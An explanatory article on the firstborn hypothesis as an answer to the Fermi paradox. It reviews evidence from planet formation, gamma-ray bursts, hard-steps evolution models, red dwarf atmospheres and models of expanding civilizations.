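# The firstborn hypothesis: are we among the first civilizations?

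## What does the firstborn hypothesis claim, and did the universe become habitable only recently?

The firstborn hypothesis is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. It holds that the universe became fit for technological life only recently, so hardly any civilizations have had time to appear before ours, let alone visit us. The paradox goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. It is hard to dismiss because crossing the galaxy should take far less time than the galaxy has existed. The physicist James Annis compared the two times in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999). Our galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old and 100,000 light years across, with a star every light year or so. A civilization that needs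 1,000 years for each hop between stars, including time to settle, would cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of the galaxy's age. If even one earlier civilization had spread this way, it should have reached us long ago.

The strict form of the hypothesis is that we are the first technological civilization, and the weak form is that we are among the first. A single older civilization would refute the strict form. The weak form allows for predecessors, but it then needs a further reason why none of them has reached the solar system, such as that they are too far away or started too recently. Either form also needs to specify a region. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" X* states the hypothesis for our own galaxy, which is a much weaker claim than that we are first in the universe.

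The firstborn hypothesis is easily confused with two other ideas. According to the rare Earth view, places suitable for complex life are rare at all times, so the lack of signs of other civilizations has nothing to do with when we arose, and it will last. Under the firstborn hypothesis, many more civilizations should appear later. The Hart-Tipler argument, named after Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, is that self-replicating probes would have overrun the galaxy by now, and since there are none here, no other technological species has ever arisen in it. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument beyond our galaxy. If such probes have been spreading at a tenth of the speed of light since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly one launch per million galaxies would have been enough to overrun half the universe. Critics have replied that the probes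 may have bypassed us on purpose, or that settlement spreads patchily and leaves large voids. Kipping answers that patchiness is more likely for settlers seeking pleasant worlds than for machines indifferent to such conditions. Even if the Hart-Tipler argument succeeds, it doesn't explain why others are absent, whereas the firstborn hypothesis offers an explanation based on a claim about astronomical history that we can check.

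### Heavy elements and old planets

The case for a late start begins with chemistry. The Big Bang left almost nothing but hydrogen and helium. Rocky planets need heavier elements, which astronomers lump together as "metals", and stars had to make them first. How long did that take? The astronomer Charles Lineweaver, in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001), worked out the chance that a star of a given metal content has an Earth-like planet as

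P(has earths) = P(makes earths) × [1 − P(destroys earths)].

Because Earth-like planets are built from metals, he assumed that the chance of forming them is zero when a star has about a tenth of the Sun's metal content, and rises linearly above that. He estimated the chance of destroying them from surveys of "hot Jupiters", giant planets that migrate inwards, destroy any young Earth on the way, and are found mostly around metal-rich stars. He then combined these chances with the history of star formation and the gradual build-up of metals in the universe.

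The delay turned out to be real but short: Earth-like planets began to form some 1.5 billion years after the first stars. In a universe 13.8 billion years old that leaves plenty of time before our own planet, which formed about 4.5 billion years ago. Lineweaver found that 74 ± 9% of the Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are older than Earth, and that the average one is older by 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years. Later work pushes the average further back. With simulated galaxy histories and planet counts from the Kepler space telescope, Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial Planets Across Space and Time*, arrived at mean ages of 7 ± 1 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars and 8 ± 1 billion for those around red dwarfs. (They also give a mean age of only 1.7 billion years for the planets on our past light cone. That is an effect of light travel: we see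 distant galaxies as they were when their planets were young.)

These are model results, but at least one very old planetary system has been observed. Campante, Barclay and colleagues (2015), in *An ancient extrasolar system with five sub-Earth-size planets*, used the oscillations of the star Kepler-444 to date it to 11.2 ± 1.0 billion years old. The star has about a fifth of the Sun's share of iron and five planets, all between Mercury and Venus in size. *Variable stars with the Kepler space telescope* (2016) points out that they orbit too close to the star to be habitable. Still, Kepler-444 establishes that rocky planets could form when the universe was less than 3 billion years old, so if the universe became habitable only recently, a shortage of metals is not the reason. Kipping adds the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce us and concludes that civilizations could have existed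 from about 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which is 6.5 billion years ago. By Annis's estimate, that is enough time to cross the galaxy 65 times.

### Gamma-ray bursts

Something else, then, must have held life back when suitable planets already existed. The leading candidate is the gamma-ray burst, a flash of high-energy radiation that comes from the death of a very massive star or, most likely, from the merger of two compact stars. Most of the harm comes after the burst. The radiation makes nitrogen oxides in the upper atmosphere, which destroy the ozone layer for years and let in ultraviolet light from the planet's own sun that kills living things.

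Annis built an answer to Fermi on this. He let the rate of bursts in a galaxy fall exponentially,

r(t) = r(0) e^(−t/τ), with τ = 2.5 billion years,

and fixed the scale so that each galaxy has had one burst every 3 million years on average over cosmic history. The gap between bursts then comes out at about 220 million years today. He put the time that evolution needs to get from the first land animals to intelligence at about 200 million years. As long as bursts came faster than that, each one reset the clock before anybody reached the stage of building telescopes. Now the gap has grown just long enough, and intelligence can arise all over the galaxy at about the same time. Annis compares this to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice once the temperature drops below a threshold.

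The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) that the relevant time is the time since a catastrophe last reset the clock, which may be far shorter than the age of the galaxy. He and Branislav Vukotić had already argued, in a 2008 paper quoted by Universe Today, that a selection effect explains why we would be living at such a special moment. In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković argues that this phase-transition picture gives the search for extraterrestrial intelligence a rational justification, despite the catastrophes it involves.

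The idea is elegant, and unlike a bare assertion that we are first, it gives a reason for the timing. But the match between the two timescales depends a good deal on the choice of τ. If τ is doubled to 5 billion years, the same formula gives a burst every 19 million years today, in which case we should not be here. Annis also acknowledges that he assumes, rather than shows, that each burst is lethal to land life across an entire galaxy.

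Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, replaced the assumption with measured burst rates. They treated 100 kilojoules per square metre, which would strip about 91% of the ozone, as a lethal dose and computed how often a planet receives one. For Earth they found a 90% chance of at least one such burst in the past 5 billion years and a 50% chance in the past 500 million. The risk is higher for planets nearer the galactic centre. It was also higher in the past, because the dangerous long bursts were more frequent and galaxies were two to four times smaller in radius, with fewer outlying regions where bursts were rare. They concluded that life like Earth's can exist in only about 10% of galaxies, and that it could not exist at all before a redshift of 0.5, or roughly 5 billion years ago. If so, Earth formed almost as soon as the universe could support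 such life, as the firstborn hypothesis requires.

But those same numbers imply that Earth has very probably been hit by a burst of the kind Piran and Jimenez call lethal, and intelligent life still arose here. They grant that nobody knows whether such an extinction is good or bad for higher life in the long run. The dispute since then has been about how much a burst sets life back.

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) give the least restrictive answer in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*. They asked what it would take to kill all life on a planet, including tardigrades, tiny animals that tolerate extreme heat, cold and radiation. Ozone loss would not be enough, because it would barely affect life in the deep sea. The oceans would have to boil. A gamma-ray burst could do this only if its beam hit the planet from within about 45 light years, and the chance of that is about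 3 in 10 billion per billion years. Life is therefore very hard to eradicate once it has started. This rules out the idea that bursts kept the early universe lifeless, but the firstborn hypothesis is about species that build technology, not life in general.

Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, studied the risk to complex life on the way to intelligence. They asked when losing the ozone layer would have wiped out our own ancestors. Earth had no lasting ozone layer until about 540 million years ago. Our ancestors lived under water, which blocks ultraviolet light well, until some 350 to 375 million years ago, and through the age of the dinosaurs they burrowed or came out at night. That leaves 100 to 200 million years of exposure. Using the lethal dose and burst rates of Piran and Jimenez, Sade and colleagues expect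 about 0.35 lethal bursts at Earth's position over 200 million years. The high-risk zone shrinks to within about 4,000 light years of the galactic centre, and the Sun is some 28,000 light years out.

One objection is that the descendants of survivors would always find a history of lucky sheltering, so our lineage is not a fair sample. Sade and colleagues could reply that other lineages would have taken over, with a delay of at most about 100 million years. Bursts would stall the evolution of intelligence only where they strike more often than every 100 to 200 million years. However, the map by Sade and colleagues covers the Milky Way, not the smaller, more violent galaxies of the distant past, about which Piran and Jimenez made their boldest claim.

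In *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) used the same lethal dose, added supernovae and the outbursts of giant black holes, and estimated what share of each galaxy's volume such events threaten. The losses are heavy before about 12 billion years ago, appreciable around 11 billion years ago and mild after that. Over our past light cone, they reduce the number of habitable planets by a factor of a few, to about 10^18. A few times 10^17 of these are older than Earth, even though the count excludes the planets of red dwarfs. The count covers only our past light cone, so it cannot be compared directly with Lineweaver's percentage.

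The same calculation weakens the case for a phase transition. Lapi and colleagues put the lethal reach of a burst at about 3,000 light years, and Piran and Jimenez at a few times that. The galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so a burst would set back life in one region and leave the rest unaffected. Bursts therefore would not give life across the galaxy a common starting time. Some other galaxy-wide catastrophe could still do so, but it would need its own evidence. Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds*, modelled civilizations that expand and take over habitable worlds, and concluded that early hostile conditions, even if they occurred, cannot alone explain why we see no signs of civilizations in other galaxies.

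### Late so far, early overall

So the universe has been forming habitable planets for most of its history, and gamma-ray bursts made only some of them uninhabitable. A better argument for the firstborn hypothesis is based on the planets that have not formed yet.

Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, reconstructed how fast galaxies of every size have formed stars and multiplied those rates by the number of planets per star. They assumed that the number of Earth-like planets per star doesn't depend on metal content, so these planets form in proportion to stars. They counted only stars of 0.6 to 1.4 solar masses and assumed that one in ten Sun-like stars has an Earth-like planet. This fraction is uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but it doesn't affect the percentages because it applies equally to past and future planets. They first found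 that Earth formed after about 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist today, which agrees with the earlier work.

The estimate of how many planets are still to form depends on how much gas is left to make stars. When Earth formed, only 8% of the gas now bound to galaxies and their dark matter haloes had turned into stars. If all the rest eventually cools and forms stars, Earth formed before 92% of the similar planets the universe will ever have. The figure is 61% for the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are due to merge and have used up more of their gas.

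The two percentages are consistent. Of every 100 Earth-like planets that will ever form, about 10 exist now. Earth formed after 8 of those 10, so it is late among existing planets but early among all 100. Behroozi and Peeples add that Earth's late formation among existing planets is weak evidence about habitability. A civilization can rank its planet by age once it has telescopes. Ours reached that point 4.6 billion years after Earth formed, while the Milky Way at its present rate takes about 20 billion years to double its stars, so few planets had time to form after Earth. If we had taken 50 billion years, we would have found that Earth was one of the older planets.

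The 92% figure could be too low, because galaxies may still draw in fresh gas from outside. It could also be too high, because it assumes that the gas they already have will form stars. Star formation has been declining for some 10 billion years, and most of the planets still to come would form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now, if the gas does cool. If only a tenth of it ever makes stars, the total drops from 100 planets to 19, and Earth precedes 11 of them, or 58%. With no further star formation at all, the figure is 20%. The claim that Earth is early overall therefore holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions about the gas, but not under the most pessimistic ones. These figures apply only to planets, and whether civilizations follow the same schedule depends on how long evolution usually takes and on whether red dwarfs can host life.

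Behroozi and Peeples also estimated how many civilizations there will ever be, assuming that Earth is the first planet to produce one, as the strict form of the hypothesis claims. If N civilizations in total are scattered at random among the planets, and a fraction f = 0.92 of planets have yet to form, the probability that the earliest civilization arises at Earth's place in the order of planet formation is proportional to N f^(N−1). They combined this with a prior proportional to 1/N, which treats each order of magnitude of N as equally likely. This gives a chance of at most 8% that ours is the only civilization there will ever be, and an expected total of 12.5. They also estimated that if the Milky Way has another civilization today, Earth would be at least the ten billionth planet in the observable universe to host one, so the strict form would be false at that scale.

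### What our date is evidence for

If most civilizations are still to come, it may seem odd that we are among the few early ones. Philosophers have two competing rules for deciding whether this oddity counts against the idea that later civilizations will arise, and an example shows how much the rules differ.

Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely before we consider our own date. World A only ever has 10 civilizations, all of which arrive by our date. World B has 1,000, of which 10 arrive by our date and 990 later, so in that world we are firstborn in the weak sense. The reference class is the set of observers or civilizations from which one reasons as if one had been drawn at random. Here it is all the civilizations that ever exist, each counted once.

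Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist in one's reference class. A random civilization is certain to arrive by our date in World A, but has only a 10 in 1,000 chance of doing so in World B. Our date therefore favours World A by 100 to 1, and the probability of World B drops from a half to about 1%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers in one's situation that it implies. Each world has 10 civilizations in our position, so the two remain equally probable. The calculation can also be done in two steps. World B first gains a factor of 100 because it has a hundred times as many civilizations, then loses that factor when we account for our early date.

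Under SSA, the result can depend on the choice of reference class, which astronomical observations cannot settle. If the class excludes civilizations that arise after our date, every member is early in both worlds, so SSA, too, favors neither world.

Behroozi and Peeples's figure of 8% depends on the same choice. Their factor N f^(N−1) is the correct weight under SIA if "our situation" means being the first civilization, on a planet formed when Earth was. Under SSA, with all civilizations in the reference class, we must divide this factor by N, because a random member of N civilizations has a 1 in N chance of being the first. With the same prior and 92% figure, the probability that we are the only civilization there will ever be then rises from 8% to 36%.

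## Will most civilizations arise after us?

Behroozi and Peeples's finding that Earth is early overall depends on how much gas will still turn into stars. In *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016) obtained a more extreme result that hardly depends on the gas. They considered how long planets stay habitable, and found that most of that time lies ahead because small stars burn their fuel very slowly. The Sun's lifetime is about 10 billion years, while that of a red dwarf with a tenth of its mass is nearly 7 trillion years.

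Their calculation follows a region of space that expands with the universe and so always contains the same matter. The chance per unit time that life appears there is

dP/dt = (1/N) ∫∫ S(t′) ξ(m) η(m) p g(t − t′, m) dm dt′.

Here S(t′) is the rate of star formation at time t′, and ξ(m) is the share of new stars with mass m. η(m) is the chance that such a star has an Earth-mass planet in its habitable zone, where surface water can be liquid, and p is the chance of life on that planet. The function g equals 1 while the star shines and 0 afterwards, and N scales the total to 1. Loeb and colleagues took S from observations up to the present and assumed it would then fade over about 50 Gyr. Fading over 20 Gyr gave practically the same answer, so the gas matters little. They gave η and p the same value for every star, so both cancel out.

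Loeb and colleagues calculate that life is most likely about ten trillion years from now, near stars of about a tenth of the Sun's mass, unless such stars are poor hosts. Counting only stars like the Sun puts the peak at about the present. Including stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass moves it a hundred times further into the future. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, has 12% of the Sun's mass. They calculate that evidence of life there would put us among the earliest 0.1%.

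This calculation assumes that life is equally likely to arise in any year on a habitable planet, so a planet that lasts a thousand times longer counts a thousand times as much. If life on a suitable planet started either promptly or never, the extra years would not make life more likely, and the timing of life would follow the timing of planet formation. Arguing for a late peak therefore requires a reason to think that evolution takes a long time.

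### The hard-steps model

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, trace the usual reason for expecting civilizations to arise late to a 1983 argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Humans took about 5 Gyr to appear, roughly half the Sun's lifetime, although evolution has no obvious connection to the physics of the Sun. If intelligent life typically evolved much faster, we should expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history. If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolved, and the few that produced it would tend to do so late.

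He attributed the long wait to hard steps, necessary steps towards advanced life whose expected waiting time far exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose one step has an expected wait of a. Over a much shorter time t, the chance that it happens is about t/a. For two steps the chance is t²/(2a₁a₂), where the 2 appears because the steps must come in the right order. For n steps it is

P ≈ tⁿ / (n! a₁a₂…aₙ).

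Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance of success by 2ⁿ. Harder steps make success rarer, but they don't change how the chance grows with time.

The same reasoning explains why completed hard steps are, on average, evenly spaced. On the rare planets that complete all n steps, the steps fall within the available time T like n points placed at random on a line. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of T/(n + 1), and the last piece is the time left over after the final step. On these planets, a step with an expected wait of 10,000 Gyr takes no longer on average than one with an expected wait of 100 Gyr, because a planet where it took much longer would have run out of time.

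*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers introduced the model in 1953 to describe cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell, and that data on when cancers appear have confirmed the power law.

If a civilization requires n hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 Gyr is (50/5)ⁿ = 10ⁿ times more likely to produce one than a planet that stays habitable for 5 Gyr. That is ten times more likely for one step and a million times for six. This rule holds only while each step remains hard over the longer period. Six steps with an expected wait of 100 Gyr each would not be hard for a planet of a small red dwarf, which would probably complete them all, though only after about 600 Gyr, far later than we arose.

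Hanson and colleagues use two durations to estimate the number of hard steps on Earth. Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 Gyr, and life appeared about 0.4 Gyr after the planet became habitable. If e hard steps have taken place in a window of 5.4 Gyr, each of these durations should be about 5.4/(e + 1). The remaining 1.1 Gyr gives e = 3.9, and the 0.4 Gyr before life gives e = 12.5. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

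The evidence for that number is weaker than it may look, because each duration is a single random draw. If the origin of life was the first hard step and we have only just completed the last, about seven steps fit the two durations best, but two steps fit only about four times worse. The date of life's origin is also uncertain. A wait of 0.2 Gyr implies 26 steps, and a wait of 0.8 Gyr implies fewer than six.

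Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals, and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 Gyr, close to the 0.9 Gyr that the model implies for five steps. However, the model implies even spacing only on average, and individual gaps should vary by about 0.8 Gyr. The actual gaps vary by 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr, so their regularity isn't extra evidence for hard steps.

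### How early are we?

Hanson and colleagues put the power law into a calculation much like Loeb's. The chance that advanced life appears at date t is proportional to

∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ ρ(b) [H(L) − H(t − b)] db,

where b is the date when a star formed and ρ(b) is the formation rate of stars suitable for life. H is the share of planets with lifetimes up to a given length, so the bracket counts planets that are still habitable at age t − b but last no longer than L. This L is the maximum habitable lifetime, the longest time any planet can support the evolution of advanced life. The power n here applies to a single planet, not to a galaxy-sized volume. With n = 1, the chance of success per year is constant, as in Loeb's calculation.

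In the standard case, planet lifetimes follow star lifetimes, and the formation of suitable stars peaks 12 Gyr after the Big Bang. Other cases use different rates of decline after the peak, and one strongly favours planets of larger stars. Our percentile rank is the share of all advanced life, past and future, that has appeared by today.

| Hard steps on a planet (n) | Maximum habitable lifetime | Our percentile rank |
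|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Gyr | below 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | below 10% |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | below 8.4%, or 12.4% if larger stars are favoured |
| any number tried | over 1,000 Gyr | below 1% in the standard case |

Our date is unremarkable only if both n and the maximum planetary lifetime are low. With a maximum of 10 Gyr, the formula gives us a rank of about 20% for two hard steps and 29% for one. If planets can last for trillions of years, even one hard step puts us in the first 1%.

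A low limit on planet lifetimes can be enough by itself to make our early date unsurprising, depending on when suitable stars formed. Hanson and colleagues chose a late peak for their formation because many studies treat the early universe as too violent for complex life. But star formation as a whole peaked about 4 Gyr after the Big Bang, and the later work on gamma-ray bursts suggests that many early planets were habitable. If the peak for suitable stars was also at 4 Gyr, our rank with six steps and a 10 Gyr limit rises from about 9% to about 47%. With a 20 Gyr limit, it is still only about 5%. Hanson and colleagues say that an earlier peak reduces the conflict only modestly, which is fair for long-lived planets but not for planets that last no longer than the Sun.

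Being early among civilizations is puzzling only under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), and only if the reference class includes future civilizations. Hanson and colleagues accept that it is a puzzle and propose that we are early because expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. Two other explanations don't depend on aliens.

### Are red dwarf planets barren?

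One possibility is that small stars are poor hosts for life. To be warm enough, their planets must orbit close in, where flares and high-energy radiation can strip away an atmosphere. Many of these planets also keep one side permanently facing the star. Loeb and colleagues say that if we assume we are typical, we must conclude that low-mass stars are hazardous to life.

Astronomers have begun to test this with the James Webb Space Telescope. When a planet passes behind its star, the drop in infrared light reveals the temperature of its day side. An atmosphere makes the day side look cooler by carrying heat to the night side and, if it contains carbon dioxide, by absorbing some of the outgoing heat. Rathcke and Buchhave (2026) report in *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* that such measurements of rocky planets around red dwarfs overwhelmingly match dark, bare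 rock. The exceptions, such as an oddly faint day side on LHS 1478 b, are tentative. Their own observations of starlight passing the edge of TRAPPIST-1 c also showed no atmosphere. These observations effectively rule out a clear nitrogen atmosphere with 1% carbon dioxide at Earth's surface pressure or above.

Cowing (2026), in *JWST Rocky Worlds DDT Observations of LTT 1445 A b and c*, reports a similar result from November 2026. LTT 1445 A b has no substantial atmosphere, with a surface pressure of at most about a tenth of Earth's. The data on planet c rule out only thick atmospheres containing carbon dioxide. But the day side of planet b is about 250 °C, so nobody expected it to be habitable. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) notes that earlier observations of this kind concentrated on strongly heated planets. The 500-hour survey that includes LTT 1445 A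 b is meant to extend the search to more temperate ones.

The evidence from habitable zones is much less clear. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) found no strong evidence for or against an atmosphere on TRAPPIST-1 e. In the University of Arizona's *A New Look at TRAPPIST-1e, an Earth-sized, Habitable-zone Exoplanet*, the researcher Sukrit Ranjan says that an earlier hint of one was more likely noise from the star. Starspots seriously complicate these measurements because they can imitate gases in a planet's air. The *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) tries to remove their effect by observing planet e close in time to planet b, which astronomers take to be airless. According to *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026), an Earth-like atmosphere remains plausible for planet e, while the data disfavour a clear one on neighbouring planet d.

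The review *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) reports no definitive atmosphere on any terrestrial planet cooler than the molten "lava worlds". In July 2026, *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* reported helium streaming from LHS 1140 b, a planet in the habitable zone. The helium was detected from the ground in 2024 but not in 2025, and the paper suggested that the escape varies. In August, *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* reported no helium in any of four Webb observations made between 2023 and 2026. It concluded that the original detection may be spurious, but couldn't exclude a signal that appears in half of the planet's transits or fewer. Two other analyses, *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b* (2026) and *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026),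 also found no lasting signal. Even if no helium is escaping, the planet could still have an atmosphere of heavier gases.

The bare-rock results make it more plausible that red dwarfs are poor hosts, but they come mostly from planets that would be uninhabitable anyway. Because of the power law, this explanation also requires almost all long-lived planets to be uninhabitable if there are many hard steps. With six hard steps and equal numbers of 5 Gyr and 50 Gyr planets, the two groups would produce the same number of civilizations even if all the 5 Gyr planets kept their atmospheres and only one in a million of the 50 Gyr planets did. A survey of a few dozen planets cannot rule out exceptions that rare. With one or two hard steps, rare exceptions matter much less.

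Some stars larger than red dwarfs are also long-lived. A star with 60% of the Sun's mass, near the upper limit for a red dwarf, lasts about 45 Gyr by the formula Loeb and colleagues use. If planets of such stars stay habitable that long, Hanson's standard calculation with three hard steps puts us in about the first 0.5% of civilizations, even if we exclude all smaller stars. So the explanation also needs a reason why planets of stars only moderately smaller than the Sun fail or stay habitable for much less time.

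Hanson and colleagues reply more generally that even if flares or a permanent night side prevent evolution from following the path it took on Earth, advanced life might arise by other paths. Their example is ocean worlds, which seem to be common and where most of these problems matter little. LHS 1140 b may be one, as Bennett and colleagues cite a model in which water makes up 9 to 19% of its mass. This is a fair warning against treating Earth's history as a list of requirements. But liquid water at the surface needs an atmosphere above it, so atmospheric loss is still a problem for ocean worlds. We also know of no technological species that developed under water.

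### Were there any hard steps?

The other explanation is that conditions on Earth, rather than a wait for improbable events, delayed our arrival. Carter had rejected a short typical timescale for evolution because he could not think of a reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the shared history of life and the Earth, answer that for most of the planet's history, its surface was unfit for humans and several of their predecessors.

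The main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Complex cells need at most 0.4% of today's level, so they became possible after the first rise. Humans need more than half of today's level, and open fires need almost 90%. By these figures, humans and fire-based industry have been possible for only the last 9% of Earth's history. We arrived late because there wasn't enough oxygen earlier. The earlier candidates for hard steps would also have become possible one after another, as life and geology changed Earth's surface.

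These steps could have been probable even though each apparently happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that some happened several times, but the other lineages died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. In other cases, the first lineage may have blocked the rest. The first microbes to release oxygen could have outcompeted any later rivals, and the oxygen destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

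If civilizations must wait for windows to open, the power law no longer holds. A planet's chance of producing a civilization stays near zero until the last window opens, then rises quickly and levels off. A planet that lasts 50 Gyr therefore has little advantage over one that lasts 5 Gyr, provided that the windows open in time on both. If all suitable planets need about as long as Earth did, civilizations appear in the order in which their planets formed, so our rank among civilizations matches Earth's rank among those planets. We might still be early, but not astonishingly so, since Behroozi and Peeples's figures imply that between 8% and 80% of suitable planets formed before Earth, depending on how much of the remaining gas forms stars.

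The oxygen record gives a good reason why humans could not have appeared a billion years ago, but it cannot explain the timing of the first life or of photosynthesis, which both came before the oxygen. For those steps, Mills and colleagues turn to less certain factors, such as the temperature of the early oceans. Geologists still dispute whether low oxygen delayed the rise of animals. A version of Carter's coincidence also remains. If oxygen builds up at a pace unrelated to the Sun's lifetime, we still need to explain why it reached a breathable level so near the end of Earth's habitable period, and not much earlier or far too late.

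Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model. They also concede that the rise of oxygen may have been improbable, in which case the hard steps would be geological and a power law would return. No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared yet. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes their proposal as an alternative to Carter's. That paper is about the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it improbable that dead matter leads to a civilization that expands through space. Observations could eventually decide between Carter's model and the proposal by Mills and colleagues. If there were no hard steps, most old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich air. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was hard, life without oxygen should be common and oxygen-rich air rare.

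However, most existing Earth-like planets are older than ours, so without hard steps, civilizations should have arisen on many of them long ago if their windows opened on a similar schedule. The timing of our arrival would then be ordinary, but the Fermi paradox would be as hard to resolve as ever, unless oxygen built up unusually fast on Earth. Mills and colleagues leave open whether the buildup was rapid, typical or slow.

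## Could expanding civilizations explain why we are early?

Hanson and colleagues explain why we are early by proposing that expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", leave no room for later ones. A grabby civilization expands steadily, lasts, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops new civilizations from arising there. A quiet civilization does not expand, does not last, or makes no visible change.

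### How the model works

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already modelled this kind of expansion. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated it like the bubbles that form and merge when water boils. Civilizations appear at random points, and each spreads outwards as a sphere, in the simplest case all at the same speed. The share of space still empty at time t is

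g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′),

where f is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of volume, and V is the volume that a sphere started at t′ has reached by t. The integral is the number of civilizations we would expect to have reached a given place by time t, and the exponential is the chance that none has. If the expected number is 0.6, for example, 55% of space is still empty.

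Olson derived f from the history of planet formation. Hanson and colleagues replaced it with the hard-steps power law, applied to a galaxy-sized volume instead of a single planet. The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in such a volume by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, where k is a timescale that determines how common these civilizations are. Once another civilization's sphere reaches the volume, no new one can arise there. The model's three free parameters are k, n and the expansion speed s. To simulate it, Hanson and colleagues scattered candidate civilizations at random in space, drew their dates of origin from the power law, and deleted each one that would have arisen inside an earlier one's sphere.

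This explanation requires only a few civilizations to expand. Hanson and colleagues argue that on Earth, species and cultures have tended to spread into empty territory when they could. They accept that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of doing the same in space, but the few that did would end up with nearly all of it.

Under the power law, this expansion sets a deadline for new civilizations to arise. On the simplified history of the universe that Hanson and colleagues mostly use, the expected number of arrivals grows as tⁿ⁺¹, or t⁷ for their middle estimate of n = 6. Suppose grabby civilizations hold 45% of space today. The formula then gives 6% when the universe was 10 Gyr old and 98% when it is 18 Gyr old. In this example, about half of all the civilizations that ever arise in empty space have done so by now, so our date is ordinary. Without expansion, we would be among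 the first 1% of civilizations, assuming six hard steps and planets that last for trillions of years.

Expansion removes the later civilizations that would have made our early date look odd, but it does not cause that date. In the earlier example, it would be much as if World B lost its 990 latecomers and became World A.

How early we seem depends on the hard steps. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson assumed that civilizations arise on planets between 4.5 and 6 Gyr old. Under that assumption, we would arise only slightly before the average civilization, even if none expanded. The case for a deadline therefore needs both hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute, and planets that last much longer than Earth.

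### Estimating the three parameters

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power n from Earth's history. The estimate of at least six hard steps applies to one planet, and they find that the power for a galaxy-sized volume is usually higher. Hard steps before Earth formed, or between our current stage and a grabby one, would raise it further, while long delays that involve no luck would lower it. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a conservative value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

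The power law roughly approximates a fuller calculation of when civilizations arise. If our rank among grabby civilizations is near the middle, it is typically accurate to within a factor of two, given at least three hard steps and planets that can last more than 50 Gyr. It is less accurate if we are among the earliest, because the later ones would then arise after star formation had faded, so the model's predictions of long waits and very large territories are less reliable.

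Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations from our date. They assume that we have some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that our time and place are typical of those where grabby civilizations begin. Our date is then equally likely to fall at any percentile of their birth dates, which determines the birth rate to within about a factor of two. This doesn't require us to become grabby. They compare it to a visitor judging a strange planet's gravity from how high a jump would go, without jumping. The estimate applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to civilizations, so our ordinary rank is an input to the model rather than a prediction of it. The model shows that such a rank is possible even with many hard steps and very long-lived planets.

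The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand comes from the absence of altered regions in our sky. If these civilizations hold a third to a half of space when a typical new one arises, we need to explain why we see none. Of all those that began at a particular date in the past, we can see the ones within a certain distance, because their light has had time to reach us. Settlers travelling at speed s have had time to reach us only from within s/c of that distance, where c is the speed of light. This smaller sphere has (s/c)³ of the volume of the larger one. At 90% of light speed, that is 73%, so most civilizations near enough for us to see would have arrived already, and we would not be here to look. At half of light speed, it is only an eighth, so most would be visible but would not have reached us.

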